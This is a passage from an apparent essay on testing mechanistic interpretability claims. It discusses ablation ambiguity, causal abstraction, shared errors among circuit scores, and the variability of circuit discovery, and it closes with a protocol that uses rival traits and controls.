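If a researcher sets B to 0, the output Y still equals X, so A alone seems to explain the network. Setting A to 0 instead makes B alone seem to explain it. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't settle the choice, because A and B are equally small. Two ablation methods could both return A and agree completely, yet fail to detect that B alone also produces the output.

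A different intervention distinguishes the accounts. When X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the account that uses only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 similarly refutes the account that uses only A. Only the account with both components matches both results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that finding these interventions was easy because the two pathways were known in advance, and that finding the right intervention in a large network is an open problem.

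Intervention tests can also become too easy to pass. In causal abstraction, researchers write down an algorithm and look for a map between its variables and the network's activations. They then swap the value of a variable between two inputs and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, a sufficiently flexible map can match any network to any algorithm.

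Most researchers avoid this result by using linear maps. But that restriction is itself an assumption about how networks store information, and Sutter and colleagues argue that without such an assumption there is no principled way to choose how flexible the maps should be. Flexible probes had a similar problem with random word tags. A linear probe and a linear intervention that agree therefore share the assumption of linearity, even if they use separate data.

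### Agreement where the mechanism is known

Researchers can measure shared errors directly in networks with built-in mechanisms. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, so that their internal computation follows a specified program. The training also stops components outside the intended circuit from affecting the output.

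Geng, Zhang and colleagues (*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, 2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from ten of these networks and from four tasks in ordinary language models. They called one circuit better if it reproduced the full model's answers more often on new prompts (or, for Greater-Than, gave more correct answers). They then checked which circuit did better on each of three common scores. One score measures the distance between two lists of output probabilities, and the other two measure the margin between correct and incorrect answers.

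Among circuits found by four discovery methods, all three scores ranked the worse circuit higher in 6.7% of comparisons on the built-in mechanisms (3,019 of 45,267) and 8.5% in the ordinary models (1,354 of 15,948). If the scores' errors were independent, their individual error rates would put these figures at about 0.8% and 3.0%, so joint errors were roughly eight and three times as frequent as they would be under independence. Part of the excess could arise because some tasks are harder for every score. Most of the joint errors were also small, and the two circuits differed by five percentage points or more in only 294 of them.

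The scores share errors partly because they come from the same runs. To test a circuit, a researcher replaces the signals from everything outside it, so the circuit receives unusual inputs. Geng and colleagues chose 100 pairs of circuits that the probability-distance score had ranked wrongly and restored some of the original signals. In 96 cases the score then ranked the better circuit higher, including on prompts not used in the search. They allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, so it would help to know how often the same search overturns a correct ranking.

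This study comes closest to testing whether agreement predicts a correct interpretation, but its three scores are versions of one method, unlike exemplar search and ablation. Also, a circuit that reproduces the model's answers better is not necessarily closer to the built-in mechanism. In nine of the ten networks with built-in mechanisms, the circuits that EAP-IG found reproduced the answers better on average than the known circuit did. Researchers could complete the test by labeling components of these networks using exemplar search, probing and ablation, then checking whether labels on which all three agree match the program more often than other labels do.

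### One task, thousands of defensible analyses

Researchers can also get different answers from one family of methods. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven choices in circuit discovery, such as what to put in place of removed activations and how to score the result, using only settings from published implementations. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small, 7,561 of 15,840 combinations produced a circuit that met the study's threshold. A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, describing which layers matter most and how large the circuit is.

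Two randomly chosen analyses led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41% of the analyses, described a large circuit mainly in the early layers. The second most common, from 28%, described a small circuit mainly in the late layers. Some statements differ only in the circuit's size, so not every difference is a contradiction. When only the layers are compared, two analyses differ 57.3% of the time.

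Circuit size causes much of the remaining variation. When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of connections, their layers differed in 27.1% of pairs, compared with 38.2% for random circuits of the same sizes, so the discovered circuits carry some information. But the 27.1% average includes very large circuits that all led to the same statement, probably because they involve almost every component. Without them, the average rises to about 45%.

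Some of these analyses would not convince a careful reader. About a third produced circuits with only ten connections, and circuits that small got roughly half the examples right, about the same as guessing between two names. Excluding circuits that cannot do the task might reduce the disagreement considerably. Mahale also notes that the study covers one model and one task. Even so, two analysts who kept the same default settings would usually have agreed, and their agreement would have been little evidence of whether another reasonable analysis supports the claim.

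Readers can judge such choices only if papers state their assumptions. Lin and Liu examined ten influential or recent papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on the assumptions needed for its causal claims, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without distinguishing the score from the claim, and three did so in part.

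The first audit used a small, hand-picked sample coded by one person. In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated section, but they worked from titles and abstracts, which are unlikely to show one. They agreed on how fully the assumptions were disclosed for only 57% of the papers. The audits are therefore better evidence that papers don't make their assumptions easy to find than that researchers ignore them.

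### A protocol for testing an interpretation

These results suggest four steps, which are easiest to see with the clock detector.

1. Name the rival traits before testing. The researcher writes down "clocks", "arcs" and "round objects", states what each predicts for every method, and chooses at least one input on which the predictions differ.
2. Run every method on matched controls. These include other units or random directions in the same layer, a network with random weights and, for anything fitted to labels, the same fit with shuffled labels. Edits should be equal in size.
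3. Report the full table. It gives the results for clocks, arcs and round objects under each method, with the reliability of each measurement and a mark wherever nobody ran the test.
4. Treat disagreement as a result. If exemplar search favours clocks and ablation does equal damage to plates, the researcher reports both and narrows the claim.

*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) has already used the full table to check measures of explanations. The table will sometimes have gaps because, as with the benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, not every concept is measured by every method. An incomplete table is still more useful than an average, because an average can hide a failed discriminant test behind strong agreement.

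Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* also rejects a single summary score and recommends reporting the overlap between methods as a main result. In the project's own work, an analysis of weights and a patching method selected almost entirely different components. The possible reasons it gives for such a result resemble those Campbell and Fiske listed for failed convergence. The third step of the protocol helps distinguish between these reasons, because a flawed method should also do badly on traits where the other methods agree.

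The protocol takes a lot of work, since three traits and three methods already require nine sets of measurements before any controls. Many controls are easy to run, however. *The Dead Salmons* points out that shuffling labels or rotating the activations requires no retraining, and that 20 random networks are enough to reach p = 0.048. That is for a single test, and a researcher who tests all 12 layers of BERT and divides the 0.05 threshold by 12 to correct for this would need at least 239 random networks. Human judgements are also expensive. When the budget is limited, an input that separates clocks from arcs should come first. Exploratory work doesn't need the protocol until someone wants to present its result as a finding.

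A harder objection is that some traits may be impossible to separate. Joshi and colleagues observe that nobody can test whether a model represents sentiment apart from topic if the two always change together in the available data. Hand-built inputs can sometimes separate such traits, as a square clock separates being a clock from being round. Where one trait contains another, a one-way test may still be possible. Sheng and Fu studied models that solve simple proofs and proofs that combine several rules. In one model, removing components that appeared only in the circuits for combined proofs lowered accuracy on those proofs but largely preserved it on the simple ones.

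If no available input or intervention separates two traits, the evidence supports only a claim that covers both. For example, a researcher who cannot find a clock without an arc should report that the unit responds to "clocks or the arcs in them" until an image of a square clock makes it possible to test the two separately.
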